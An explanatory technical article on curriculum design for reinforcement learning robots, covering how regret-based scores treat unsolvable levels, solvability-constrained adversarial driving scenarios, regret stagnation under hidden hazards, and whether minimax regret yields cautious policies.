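Positive value loss counts the times when the learner did better than it predicted. Even with accurate predictions, lucky attempts before the unavoidable fall contribute 0.125 on average at the first step. Errors in the value estimate can also produce a positive score when every attempt earns zero. Suppose a robot in a sealed maze predicts a return of 0.2, raises its prediction to 0.8 when it sees an opening, and finds a dead end 20 steps later. The rise adds 0.6 to the sum of errors at the first step. The later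 drop to zero would subtract 0.8 at full weight, but with λ = 0.95, the setting in Rutherford and colleagues' experiments, an error 20 steps ahead has a weight of only 0.36. Ignoring discounting, the sum is 0.6 − 0.29 = 0.31. The average over the whole episode is only about 0.015, but this would still rank the maze above a mastered level with accurate predictions, which scores zero.

Learnability, p(1−p), is zero for impossible levels and for solvable ones the learner has never solved. It can also miss levels the learner solves only rarely. If the true success rate is 5%, ten attempts will all fail 60% of the time.

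The table compares the scores on three invented levels, assuming accurate value estimates. For positive value loss, the table shows the contribution of the first step.

| Score | Impossible, every attempt earns 0 | Impossible, return varies by chance | Solvable for a return of 1, but never yet solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact regret | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PAIRED, four antagonist attempts | 0 | 0.30 | 0 if the antagonist fails too |
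| Maximum Monte Carlo, ten attempts | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only exact regret distinguishes the simplest kind of impossible level from a solvable level that no agent has solved yet. The practical scores give both levels zero, which is correct only for the impossible one.

By contrast, Rutherford and colleagues' near-exact regret, 1−p, gives impossible levels the highest possible score, 1, because the success rate p is zero on them. This explains why it worked only with solvable maps. They also tried a version that favours low success rates but gives a score of zero to levels the learner never solves. It did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

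A map with several robots can be partly solvable. Rutherford and colleagues add up the learnability of the individual robots, so their method sometimes selects maps where one robot cannot reach its goal. They still consider these maps useful because the other robots can complete their tasks.

### How many unsolvable levels reach the learner?

The clearest measurement comes from Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*. Their method, ATLAS, varies both the instruction and the grid world in which the learner carries it out. A typical instruction is to go to a ball and then to a red square. The program draws the instruction and the world independently, and only 2.7% of random combinations were solvable. For example, the instruction may call for opening a red door in a world that has no doors.

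The share of solvable combinations in the Robust PLR and ACCEL buffers nevertheless grew steadily during training and came close to 100%, faster with ACCEL. Since both methods train only on levels from the buffer, impossible combinations took up simulator time but led to few training updates. Domain randomisation trained on whatever the program drew and solved almost none of the test problems.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then restricted the sampler to instructions that mention only objects present in the world, which raised the share of solvable levels from 2.7% to 83.4%. Agents trained with domain randomisation now solved about 92% of the hand-designed test problems, matching those trained with PLR and ACCEL, which had improved by only 1 to 3%. In this domain, the advantage of regret-based selection came almost entirely from filtering out impossible levels, and a simple change to the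 sampler removed most of them.

ATLAS suited the scores well because the learner earned 1 for completing the instruction and 0 otherwise. Returns in JaxNav vary much more between failures, and the scores filtered out unsolvable maps less completely there. Rutherford and colleagues found that maps selected for learnability were solvable considerably more often than those in PLR's buffer.

Their success rates also limit the share of maps that can be unsolvable. An unsolvable map has a success rate of zero, so if the average success rate in a buffer is 85%, at most 15% of its maps can be unsolvable. The limit is 15% or 16% for PLR, depending on the score, and between 3% and 6% for ACCEL. For random maps it is 31%, although a different learner attempted those. The true shares may be lower, because some of the maps where the robot failed were probably difficult but solvable. Learnability in PLR's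 buffers was only 0.02, and it would have been much higher if the robot had solved each map about half the time, so most of the failures came from maps that the robot almost never solved.

The evidence on PAIRED is less direct. Dennis and colleagues plotted the average shortest-path length in its mazes, counting unsolvable mazes as zero. This average grew during training, which means that many of the mazes must have been solvable, but it does not show how many were unsolvable.

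### Checking levels directly

In a maze, a program can search for a route from start to goal and discard any level that has none. Rutherford and colleagues used this kind of check for their test maps. The check is fast, and it is exact if the search allows the same movements as the robot. One of the lava rooms that ACCEL produced looks blocked, but Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that it is solvable because the learner can move diagonally. A search limited to four directions would have rejected it.

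A robot can't always follow a route that exists on the map. In the tests with four robots, Rutherford and colleagues checked each robot's path separately, so a map could pass even if two robots had to go through the same narrow corridor in opposite directions. A clear path could also be too steep or slippery for a walking robot.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that guaranteeing solvability may require solving the problem while generating it. In their grid world, for example, the right key may lie behind the door it opens. Some levels are solvable at the start, but the learner can make them impossible by its own actions. In one of their test problems, the learner has to end up facing a square, and opening a particular door makes this impossible.

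One way to avoid unsolvable tasks is to build tasks from what the learner has already done. If the learner completes only part of an instruction, ATLAS can turn that part into a new instruction. The new instruction is solvable because the learner has already completed it, unless a later edit breaks it. Edits that shorten instructions this way were rare in the buffers because they only apply when an attempt ends partway through an instruction. They also cannot produce anything harder than the learner has already managed.

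The evolutionary method POET uses a cruder check, keeping only terrain on which a walker's return is between 50 and 300. The lower limit removes impossible terrain, but also solvable terrain that is still too hard. Someone must also choose new limits for each task. Parker-Holder and colleagues present regret as a replacement for these hand-set limits and write that ACCEL's minimax-regret objective ensures solvable levels. That is true for exact regret when all failures are equally bad, but it isn't guaranteed for positive value loss.

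A designer can also limit the level space, for example by capping the height of steps or the force of a shove, as the first part of PAIRED's hopper test did. Tight limits remove difficult levels as well as impossible ones. If the limits are loose, allowed values of several parameters can still combine into an impossible level, such as a step of allowed height at the top of a slippery but allowed slope.

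### AlignADV: traffic hazards that an expert can survive

In traffic, solvability depends on how other vehicles move, so neither a path search nor a cap on single parameters works well. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie et al., 2026) uses a simulated expert driver instead. Its method, AlignADV, starts from 480 recorded nine-second traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A motion-forecasting network generates 32 possible future paths for another vehicle in the scene, and the program picks the one most likely to cause a collision with the learner's car.

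With no further restriction this would be failure-maximising generation. AlignADV adds a constraint, so that the generator's goal is to

minimise J(π, φ), subject to max J(π′, φ) ≥ δ.

Here J(π, φ) is the expected return of the learner π in scenario φ, the maximum runs over all policies π′, and δ is a minimum level of safety. The formula uses the same two quantities as regret but combines them differently. Suppose δ is 0.5. In scenario A, the learner's return is 0.2 and the best policy's is 1.0. In scenario B, the learner's return is 0.1 and the best policy's is 0.5. Under AlignADV's objective, B ranks higher because the learner's return is lower there. A regret-maximising generator would choose A, where the regret is 0.8, compared with 0.4 in B.

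The best policy is unknown, so the expert stands in for it. The expert follows fixed rules, controls the car precisely and knows exactly where every other vehicle is about to go. Mei and colleagues use it to tune the generator before the driving policy starts training:

1. The program runs the expert against the proposed paths in each scene.
2. It labels a path solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.
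3. It pairs a solvable path with an unsolvable one from the same scene. If the expert fails on all the paths, the program prefers those that let the expert get further. It skips scenes where the expert always succeeds.
4. It trains the generator to make the preferred path in each pair more likely and the other one less likely.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a technique known mainly from training language models on human preferences. It minimises

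L = −E[ log σ( β log(G(τ_w)/G_ref(τ_w)) − β log(G(τ_l)/G_ref(τ_l)) ) ],

where τ_w is the preferred path, τ_l is the rejected one, and G and G_ref are the probabilities that the tuned and the original generator assign to a path. The function σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. The coefficient β, here 0.05, governs how far the tuned generator can move away from the original.

Tuning cut the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20, raising the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The remaining scenarios stayed about as dangerous. Mei and colleagues measured danger by time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Its minimum averaged 0.582 seconds before tuning and 0.577 seconds afterwards. The paths also stayed about as varied, with the average distance between them falling from 2.77 to 2.71 metres.

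These percentages correspond to 15,360 paths, or 32 for each of the 480 scenes, so the count seems to include scenes on which the generator was tuned. The same expert supplied both the tuning labels and the later verdicts. Fewer than 4% of the paths were unsolvable initially, although the share may have been higher among the attacks the program selected, because it looked for collisions.

### What the solvable scenarios did for driving

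AlignADV's other component chooses which scenarios the learner practises. It uses a separate network to predict the learner's probability of success, p, and samples each scenario in proportion to 1−p. Mei and colleagues call the approach learnability-guided, but 1−p, unlike p(1−p), gives the most weight to scenarios where the learner is almost sure to fail. An impossible scenario would get the highest weight, so the sampler depends on the generator to keep such scenarios rare.

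The predictor receives a "behavioural fingerprint", Mei and colleagues' term for the learner's actions in 149 standard situations. It also receives the actions and value estimates from 20 moments in an earlier run of the scenario. It predicted success or failure correctly 73% of the time, and 88.5% of the time in the 10% of cases where it was most confident of failure. The program updates the predictions every 25,000 steps during the million-step training run. Training starts with no new attacks, and their share rises to 90% of episodes by the halfway point.

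Mei and colleagues trained on 382 scenes and kept 98 for testing. The table gives their results, with the spread between training runs. "Replay" means training on the recorded traffic alone. The methods in the last three rows use the solvable attacks and differ in how they choose scenarios. The methods in the rows above choose scenarios at random.

| Training | Crashes, normal traffic | Route completed, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, adversarial traffic |
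|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 73.69% ± 1.99 | 40.31% ± 1.49 | 65.77% ± 1.05 |
| Unconstrained attacks | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% ± 1.53 | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 67.68% ± 2.39 |
| Solvable attacks | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% ± 1.14 | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 70.10% ± 1.54 |
| Fixed difficulty ranking | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 74.47% ± 2.44 | 35.50% ± 4.37 | 66.21% ± 3.69 |
| Past performance | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 77.13% ± 0.69 | 34.97% ± 1.85 | 69.22% ± 1.31 |
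| Full AlignADV | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 79.30% ± 1.54 | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 71.66% ± 1.93 |

Making the attacks solvable lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.16 percentage points, which is less than the spread between runs. The 2.5-point improvement in adversarial traffic is somewhat more convincing. The full method's crash rate in normal traffic is 26% lower than with unconstrained attacks, but most of that improvement appeared only with the new sampler. Mei and colleagues did not test the sampler with unconstrained attacks, so the results do not show how much its benefit depends on the attacks being solvable.

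AlignADV also reached a crash rate below 16% in normal traffic after 564,274 steps, 40.6% fewer than training with unconstrained attacks needed. That comparison depends heavily on the threshold, because unconstrained training took almost the whole run to get below 16% and finished at 15.95%.

### What the expert's success proves

If the expert survives a scenario, some sequence of steering and braking avoids the collision. The learner may not be able to find that sequence, because the expert knows how the other vehicles will move and the learner does not. For example, if a van is about to pull out from behind a parked lorry, the expert can brake before the van becomes visible. A driver without that knowledge would have to slow down for every parked lorry.

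The expert's failure is even weaker evidence that a scenario is unsolvable. The expert brakes for threats from the front or side, and accelerates away from threats from behind if the road ahead is clear. It steers only to follow the lane, so it never swerves. A scenario that a good driver would survive by swerving therefore counts as unsolvable, and tuning makes the generator less likely to produce it. Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the expert with a group of more advanced ones, which should reduce this problem.

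The label also excludes two kinds of scenarios that matter for careful driving. If the only safe response is to stop and wait, the expert may avoid a crash but complete less than 85% of its route, so the program labels the scenario unsolvable. The program also treats all collisions alike, so it rejects scenarios where the driver can't prevent a crash but could make it much less severe. A method that used exact regret would keep those scenarios if the reward reflected crash severity.

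### Do impossible scenarios teach excessive caution?

Mei and colleagues argue that unsolvable scenarios make a policy overly conservative. A car that crashes whatever it does gets a large penalty and little information about which action would have been better. But if every action leads to the same penalty, the learner has no more reason to slow down than to speed up. Unsolvable scenarios can make the policy more cautious only if the learner confuses them with solvable ones and holding back avoids the penalty.

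An invented example shows how common they would have to be. Success earns 1, a crash costs 1, and standing still earns 0. The learner succeeds on 90% of the solvable levels it attempts and crashes on the rest. It always crashes when it attempts an impossible level, and it cannot tell the two kinds apart. If a share q of the levels is impossible, attempting every level earns on average

0.8(1 − q) − q = 0.8 − 1.8q.

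Standing still becomes the better choice once more than 44% of the levels are impossible. For a beginner that succeeds on only 60% of solvable levels, the threshold is 17%. Impossible levels are therefore most likely to make a learner stand still early in training, but a share of 4%, like that in AlignADV's original generator, would be too small to do this to either learner.

The driving results do not show excessive caution either. An overly cautious policy should complete less of its route, but training with unconstrained attacks raised route completion above that of replay alone, from 73.69% to 75.73% in normal traffic and from 65.77% to 67.68% in adversarial traffic. Solvable attacks raised it further, so impossible scenarios may have slightly hindered learning. Mei and colleagues did not report speeds or following distances, which would have measured caution more directly.

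Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that some of their two-legged walkers learned to avoid falling instead of learning to walk. This explanation fits the invented example better, because standing still avoided the penalty for a fall. However, they did not test it, and the training terrain may have been too hard for those walkers without being impossible. In the ATLAS experiments, 97% of the randomly drawn problems were impossible, but failure carried no penalty. The learner had nothing to gain by holding back, so domain randomisation probably failed there because it wasted practice on impossible problems.

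## What happens when the robot cannot sense the hazard?

A hazard that the robot cannot sense can stall regret-based training or make the robot misjudge how likely the hazard is. When two levels look the same to the robot's sensors but require different actions, no policy that relies on those sensors can act optimally in both, so some regret always remains. A generator that uses exact regret may then keep choosing those levels and neglect others where the robot could still improve. A curriculum can also show a hidden hazard more or less often than the robot will meet it in use, so the robot learns to expect it too often or too rarely. ReMiDi addresses the first problem and SAMPLR addresses the second, but all reported tests of both methods were in simulation.

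### Two floors under the same covering

Suppose a legged robot comes to a strip of floor covered by a plastic sheet. The floor is either firm or too weak to hold the robot, and the robot cannot sense which. It can walk across the strip or go around it. The returns in this example are invented.

| Level | Walk across | Go round | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm floor | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
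| Weak floor | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the robot could sense which floor lay under the sheet, it could have zero regret on both levels. Without that information, always walking across has a regret of 1.5 on the weak floor, and always going round has a regret of 0.5 on the firm one. Choosing at random can lower the maximum regret. If the robot walks across with probability x, its regret is 0.5(1 − x) on the firm floor and 1.5x on the weak floor. Both are 0.375 at x = 1/4. No policy limited to the robot's sensors has a lower maximum, so this regret is irreducible. The minimax regret policy therefore walks across a quarter of the time, even when the floor is weak.

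*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) proves that, for a choice between two actions, missing information causes irreducible regret exactly when each action is strictly better in some situation that the robot cannot rule out. If going round were as quick as walking across, the robot could always go round and have no regret, even without sensing the hazard.

The lowest average regret that the robot can achieve also depends on how common each situation is. If a share w of covered floors is weak, this minimum is the smaller of 1.5w and 0.5(1 − w). It is only 0.03 when 2% of the floors are weak, but 0.375 when 25% are. A regret-maximising generator can therefore increase regret by making weak floors much more common than in real buildings.

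### How learning stops elsewhere

We can add a staircase that the robot senses perfectly, where its regret is 0.3 and practice could reduce that to zero. A generator that uses exact regret still chooses the covered floors, because their regret is higher, at 0.375. That regret cannot fall any further, so the generator never chooses the staircase. Using exact regret does not exclude the floors, because a better return is possible on each of them separately.

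Beukman, Coward and colleagues call this regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. The minimax regret rule cannot correct it, because the robot's largest regret is already as low as possible and the rule ranks all policies with the same largest regret equally, whether or not they can climb the stairs.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how much this can cost. They study whether regret-based training prevents a policy from pursuing the wrong goal in new situations. When the policy can observe everything about the level, a policy within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret also comes within ε of the best average return on any mix of levels. When it cannot, the permitted shortfall grows to ε + g, where

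g = (lowest achievable maximum regret) − (lowest achievable average regret on the levels met in use).

In a building with staircases and no covered floors, the second term is zero. The robot could then earn 0.375 less than the best available policy, even after perfect minimax regret training.

### Experiments built to show stagnation

Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with Robust PLR and with a version of Robust PLR that selects levels for low return instead of high regret. They gave the regret-based methods exact regret where they could calculate it, so that errors in estimating regret could not explain the results.

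The researchers' simplest test had six levels and two actions. In each level, one action earned a reward of 0.1, 0.7 or 1.0, and the other lost the same amount. When each level had its own observation, ordinary regret-based training reached zero regret on all six. The researchers then grouped the levels into pairs that looked the same but needed opposite actions. The generator soon offered only the pair with the largest rewards, where the learner could do no better than guess, and the learner stopped improving on the other two pairs. ReMiDi reached the lowest achievable maximum regret on all three pairs.

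In the T-maze test, half of the randomly generated levels were ordinary mazes. The rest were T-mazes, which are T-shaped corridors with an invisible goal at one end of the crossbar. The reward was 1 for turning the right way and -1 for turning the wrong way. A learner that guesses averages 0, so its regret is 1, while regret in an ordinary maze was at most 0.9. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on the standard hand-designed test mazes. ReMiDi trained on T-mazes at first, then moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of the test mazes.

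In a second maze test, the generator could replace all of the learner's observations with zeros. Robust PLR again trained the learner almost entirely on the levels with irreducible regret. The learner still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than one trained with ReMiDi, so stagnation does not always leave a learner unable to do the task.

The lever game has 64 levers, one of them correct. When the learner can see which lever is correct, choosing it gives a reward of 1 and choosing any other gives −1. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10. Random guessing then has a regret of about 19.7, while regret with a visible answer can never exceed 2. The policies trained with ReMiDi and Robust PLR both found the hidden lever about once in 64 attempts, which is as good as guessing can be, and both satisfy minimax regret. When the answer was visible, the ReMiDi policy always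 chose correctly, but the Robust PLR policy failed because it had rarely trained on such levels.

The last test used four simulated bodies in the physics simulator Brax. In one kind of level, the robot had to walk forward while the level multiplied its motor commands by unknown factors. In the other kind, it had to choose the correct sign for one motor command with no information about which sign was correct. The reward was 10,000 for a correct choice and −10,000 for a wrong one, and either choice ended the episode. The table gives returns for walking without disturbances, averaged over ten training runs.

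| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Selection for low return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

The differences are large, but the reward for guessing is also large, at about 30 times the best walking return in the table. The robot also received a signal indicating which kind of level it was in, so ReMiDi could easily separate the two kinds. The final test had no disturbances, so it measured whether the robot had learned to walk at all, not how well it coped with altered motor commands.

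### How common is stagnation?

Beukman and colleagues say that they designed these tasks to have high irreducible regret. They say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks because one policy can often do well on every level, and because commonly used scores measure regret imperfectly.

The second reason is only partly reassuring, because the usual scores would also favour the T-maze. This happens if the learner guesses, correctly predicts an average return of zero and has found the goal at least once. Maximum Monte Carlo then gives the level a score of 1, the same as exact regret, and positive value loss averages 0.5. A mastered maze with accurate predictions scores zero on both.

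Monette and colleagues cite regret stagnation as one reason to look beyond regret, and they turn to learnability, p(1−p), where p is the learner's success rate. But a learner that guesses at random at the T-maze junction succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible learnability, 0.25. A learner that always turned left would always succeed on one version of the maze and always fail on the other, so learnability would be zero on both. Guessing at random among the 64 hidden levers gives a learnability of only 0.015. Whether learnability avoids stagnation therefore depends on how many options the learner is guessing between and whether it guesses at random.

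### How ReMiDi moves on

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) aims for Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, a stricter goal than minimax regret. The policy must first minimise its largest regret over all levels. Its behaviour is then locked in every situation that can arise on the levels the generator chose. Without changing that behaviour, the policy minimises its largest regret over the remaining levels, and the process repeats until the generator has used every level.

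A "situation" means everything the robot has observed and done so far in the episode. In the earlier example, the first round locks the robot's behaviour at the plastic sheet. In the second round, the generator can choose only the staircase, so regret there can fall from 0.3 to zero. ReMiDi lets the robot keep learning in other situations, but the robot still walks onto a weak floor a quarter of the time.

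Beukman and colleagues built their practical version on Robust PLR:

1. The program runs Robust PLR for 1,000 rounds and keeps the resulting buffer of high-regret levels.
2. It starts a new, empty buffer.
3. When it samples a new level, it repeats the learner's actions on every level in the earlier buffers and compares the observations.
4. If the observations match those from an earlier level all the way through, it rejects the new level. Otherwise the level can enter the new buffer in the usual way.
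5. It trains the learner on the new buffer, but only on the parts of each episode that look different from the earlier levels.
6. After another 1,000 rounds it starts the next buffer, up to a fixed number. The maze experiments used four buffers.

If every round reaches a Nash equilibrium and the number of levels is finite, the final policy still has the lowest possible maximum regret. Each round leaves regret unchanged on the levels from earlier rounds and never raises the largest regret on the remaining levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recommend this kind of refinement for the shortfall g.

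The guarantee does not ensure the lowest possible regret on the later levels, because the locked behaviour can prevent it. Suppose one staircase lies behind a covered strip that is always firm. The robot cannot know this when it reaches the sheet, so it has to behave as it did in the first round.

Applying minimax regret afresh at every moment, given what the robot has seen so far, can go badly wrong. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, an agent receives a signal that correctly identifies which of two levels it is in 99% of the time, and it then has to bet 100 dollars on the answer. Following the signal earns 98 dollars on average, for a regret of 2. But an agent that applies minimax regret after seeing the signal gives both levels equal weight, since neither is impossible. It therefore bets at random, and its regret is 100. A robot that made decisions this way would ignore a floor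 sensor that is nearly always right.

Step 3 is the main obstacle to using ReMiDi on a robot, because the program has to know whether the learner could have seen the same things on an earlier level. In a deterministic simulator, it can check by repeating the actions. With realistic sensor noise, two episodes would almost never match exactly, so two identical covered floors would appear different. Beukman and colleagues suggest learning a model of how likely each sequence of observations is on the earlier levels, but they did not test one. Their implementation also trains a single network throughout, so later updates can change behaviour that the theory treats as fixed.

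### When a curriculum teaches the wrong odds

Even if training never stalls, a curriculum can mislead the robot about how common a hidden hazard is. If a share w of the floors is weak, walking across earns 1 − 2w on average and going round earns 0.5, so walking across is better when fewer than 25% of the floors are weak. Suppose the real share is 2%, but the curriculum raises it to 40% because weak floors produce a lot of regret. The robot learns to go round every plastic sheet. In real buildings it earns 0.5 per sheet, while walking across would earn 0.96.

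*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift. It shows that the mismatch does no harm if the robot's observations completely reveal the level and the curriculum includes every level the robot may meet. If the robot could see through the sheet, it would choose correctly no matter how often weak floors appeared in training. The mismatch matters for features of the level that remain uncertain given everything the robot has observed, which the paper calls aleatoric parameters.

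One solution is to let the curriculum choose everything except the hidden features and to draw those at their real frequencies. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. The robot trains with the right odds but gets little practice with rare hazards. If 2% of floors are weak, it can practice pulling a leg out of a hole on only one covered floor in 50.

### SAMPLR's imagined next step

SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched PLR, keeps the skewed choice of levels but corrects what the learner experiences after each action. In the version that Jiang and colleagues tested, training on a replayed level works as follows:

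1. The learner observes its situation and picks an action.
2. The program copies the exact physical state into a second simulator.
3. In the second simulator, it redraws the features that are still hidden. It uses their real frequencies, updated by what has happened in the episode so far.
4. It carries out the action there and records the reward and the next state.
5. The learner trains on this "fictitious transition", and the program uses it to score the level. The episode itself continues in the original simulator.

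The curriculum can therefore put the robot in a hole with any frequency, so that the robot learns to get out. But when the robot decides whether to step onto the sheet, the floor is firm in 98% of the imagined outcomes.

Jiang and colleagues modelled black ice in this way. Each section of a racing track is icy with probability q, and q itself varies from track to track according to a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which has a mean of 1/16, or about 6%. After the car has crossed n sections, k of them icy, the expected share of ice on the rest of the track is

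(1 + k)/(16 + n).

The estimate rises to 6/36, or 17%, if 5 of the first 20 sections were icy, and falls to 1/36, or 3%, if none were. SAMPLR then resamples the ice ahead at this estimated rate, regardless of what the curriculum put there.

At equilibrium, a SAMPLR policy comes within some small ε of the best decisions given the real odds and what the robot has seen, on every level, including rare ones. Training at the real frequencies guarantees this only for the average over levels, so a policy could fall short by 100ε on a level that occurs 1% of the time. In the example, a perfect SAMPLR policy would walk across every covered floor and fall through all the weak ones, because they are rare and the penalty for a fall is only 1. Going round would be the better choice only if the penalty were more than 24.

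SAMPLR needs a simulator that can start from any physical state, and it needs the real frequencies or an estimate of them from samples. Its curriculum must also give every level that occurs in reality some chance of appearing. Beukman and colleagues point out that regret stagnation breaks this condition, because the generator may choose only levels with irreducible regret. SAMPLR therefore does not replace ReMiDi, but the two could perhaps be combined, since Jiang writes in his thesis that fictitious transitions can in principle be added to earlier environment-design methods.

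### Fruit and black ice

Jiang and colleagues first tested the idea in a game where the learner kicks its way through up to eight locked rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the learner cannot tell which. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and the wrong fruit earns nothing. The apple is correct 70% of the time, so always choosing it earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, while always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3. The banana is therefore the better choice, even though it is usually wrong.

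The apple becomes the better choice once it is correct more than 10/13, or 77%, of the time, so a small shift in the curriculum can reverse the decision. Robust PLR caused much larger shifts. When a learner favours the banana, its regret is highest on levels where the apple is correct, and the reverse is true when it switches to the apple. The share of apple levels in training therefore swung back and forth, and Robust PLR finished with the lowest return. Domain randomisation had the right odds, but its learner rarely got through the rooms, and its return levelled off at about 1. Robust PLR with naive grounding learned to choose the banana and to get through more rooms. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding in this game because the hidden fruit affects only the final reward.

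The black ice test shows where they differ. The ice is invisible in the camera image and has no friction, so the car cannot accelerate or brake on it. The researchers trained policies for five million steps on random tracks with the ice distribution above, then tested them on the 20 Formula 1 tracks. The table gives mean returns over ten training runs.

| Share of icy track | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
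|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, about 6% on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

With a realistic amount of ice, naive grounding and SAMPLR do equally well. SAMPLR does better on very icy tracks, most clearly at 40% and 60% ice. At 20%, its lead over naive grounding is about as large as the uncertainty in the two averages. No method drives well once most of the track is icy.

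The paper opens with the concern that a curriculum will include too much ice and produce a driver that crawls along dry roads. In the experiment, Robust PLR instead trained the driver on too little ice. Jiang and colleagues suggest that replay favoured ice-free tracks because they allow higher returns, and therefore higher regret. The experiment supports the general claim that a curriculum can distort how often a hazard appears, but it does not show that a curriculum can make a driver overly timid.

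SAMPLR was also tested under ideal conditions. Its second simulator modeled the first perfectly, and the program had access to the true ice distribution and a record of which sections had been icy. A team training a delivery robot would have to estimate how often floors give way, and an error in that estimate would affect the robot's decisions.

### Closer to robots

There seems to be no published test of ReMiDi or SAMPLR on a physical robot. The closest robotics work is *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (2024), in which Wang, Xu and colleagues train a wheeled robot to navigate tight spaces. They start from PAIRED's antagonist and regret signal, and with a fixed probability they replace the generator's level with one from a set of real-world tasks. They also train the generator to produce levels that resemble those tasks. Their robot succeeded in 82% of test runs, 6.8% better than an earlier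 method based on PAIRED and 6.5% better than a curriculum designed by experts.

Those tests used simulated, computer-generated obstacle courses. The robot's laser scanner could detect the obstacles, so the results provide little evidence about hidden hazards. Mixing in some realistic levels only partly corrects the odds. If half of the levels had 2% weak floors and the other half had 40%, the robot would still train on an average of 21%.

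Four-legged robots that walk without seeing the terrain would be a natural test for ReMiDi and SAMPLR. In the benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues, every level begins with a flat patch, so the robot takes its first steps without knowing whether stairs, a slope or trenches lie ahead. The benchmark compares fourteen curricula on five such robots, but includes neither method. It also doesn't calculate exact regret, so nobody knows how much of these robots' regret is irreducible.

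## Does minimising regret make a policy cautious?

Minimising regret makes a policy cautious only if the reward penalises harm heavily enough. It also discourages needless caution, because a robot that stops when it could safely continue earns less reward than it could have. Researchers who want more direct control over harm usually limit a separate measure of harm or train the policy to do better in its worst outcomes, and some have built curricula around these objectives.

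### A floor that may be icy

Suppose a delivery robot cannot tell dry floor from ice. It can go fast, go slowly or stop, with these invented returns:

| Choice | Return on dry floor | Return on ice | Regret on dry floor | Regret on ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go slowly | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If 1% of floors are icy, going fast has the highest average return, 0.98, compared with 0.69 for going slowly. Among these three fixed choices, minimax regret selects going slowly, because its largest regret, 0.3, is the smallest. Maximin selects stopping, because the robot then never earns less than 0. Under minimax regret, stopping is as bad as going fast, since both have a largest regret of 1.

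Now suppose the penalty for falling is ten times as large, so that on ice the robot earns −10 for going fast and −2 for going slowly. The regret of going slowly on ice rises to 2, and minimax regret also favours stopping. The switch comes when the penalty is five times that in the table, because the regret of going slowly on ice is then 1, the same as the regret of stopping on dry floor. The average return also depends on the penalty, but with so little ice it favours going slowly only once the penalty is about 37 times that in the table.

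Choosing at random makes the robot slightly bolder. With the original costs, going fast on one floor in 11 and slowly on the rest lowers the largest regret from 0.3 to 0.27. With the higher costs, the best mixture is to go slowly 37% of the time and stop otherwise, which lowers the largest regret from 1 to 0.74.

Regret-based training produces this caution by showing the robot more ice. With the original rewards, a regret-maximising generator at equilibrium makes 27% of floors icy instead of 1%. At that share, going fast and going slowly have the same average return. SAMPLR restores the real odds during training, so it would train the robot to go fast. The distorted odds can therefore be an advantage if the designer thinks the reward understates how bad a fall is.

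### Limiting a separate safety cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward. The designer defines a safety cost c, such as 1 for each fall, and looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σ γ^t r_t ], subject to E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ D,

where D is the highest expected cost that the designer will accept.

Suppose the robot always falls when it goes fast on ice, and falls on a fifth of icy floors when it goes slowly. If 1% of floors are icy, going fast causes ten falls per 1,000 floors and going slowly causes two. A limit of five falls per 1,000 floors rules out always going fast, however large the reward for speed. But the limit applies to an average over an assumed mix of floors. If 5% of floors are icy instead, going slowly causes ten falls per 1,000 floors and breaks the limit.

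Many algorithms enforce the limit by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward and raising λ while the policy exceeds the limit. According to *CSPO*, a 2026 paper on such methods, this correction often comes late, so the policy oscillates and keeps violating the limit for a long time.

Heavy penalties early in training can make a policy too cautious to complete its task. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a grid world where the learner has to cross an island without stepping into the water. After early failures, a learner that saw only an image of the grid gave nearly every move a low value and moved back and forth near the start until time ran out. When its input also included the distance to the nearest water, it explored more and learned to reach the goal. The paper's method trains a network to supply similar information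 by predicting how many steps away the next unsafe event is.

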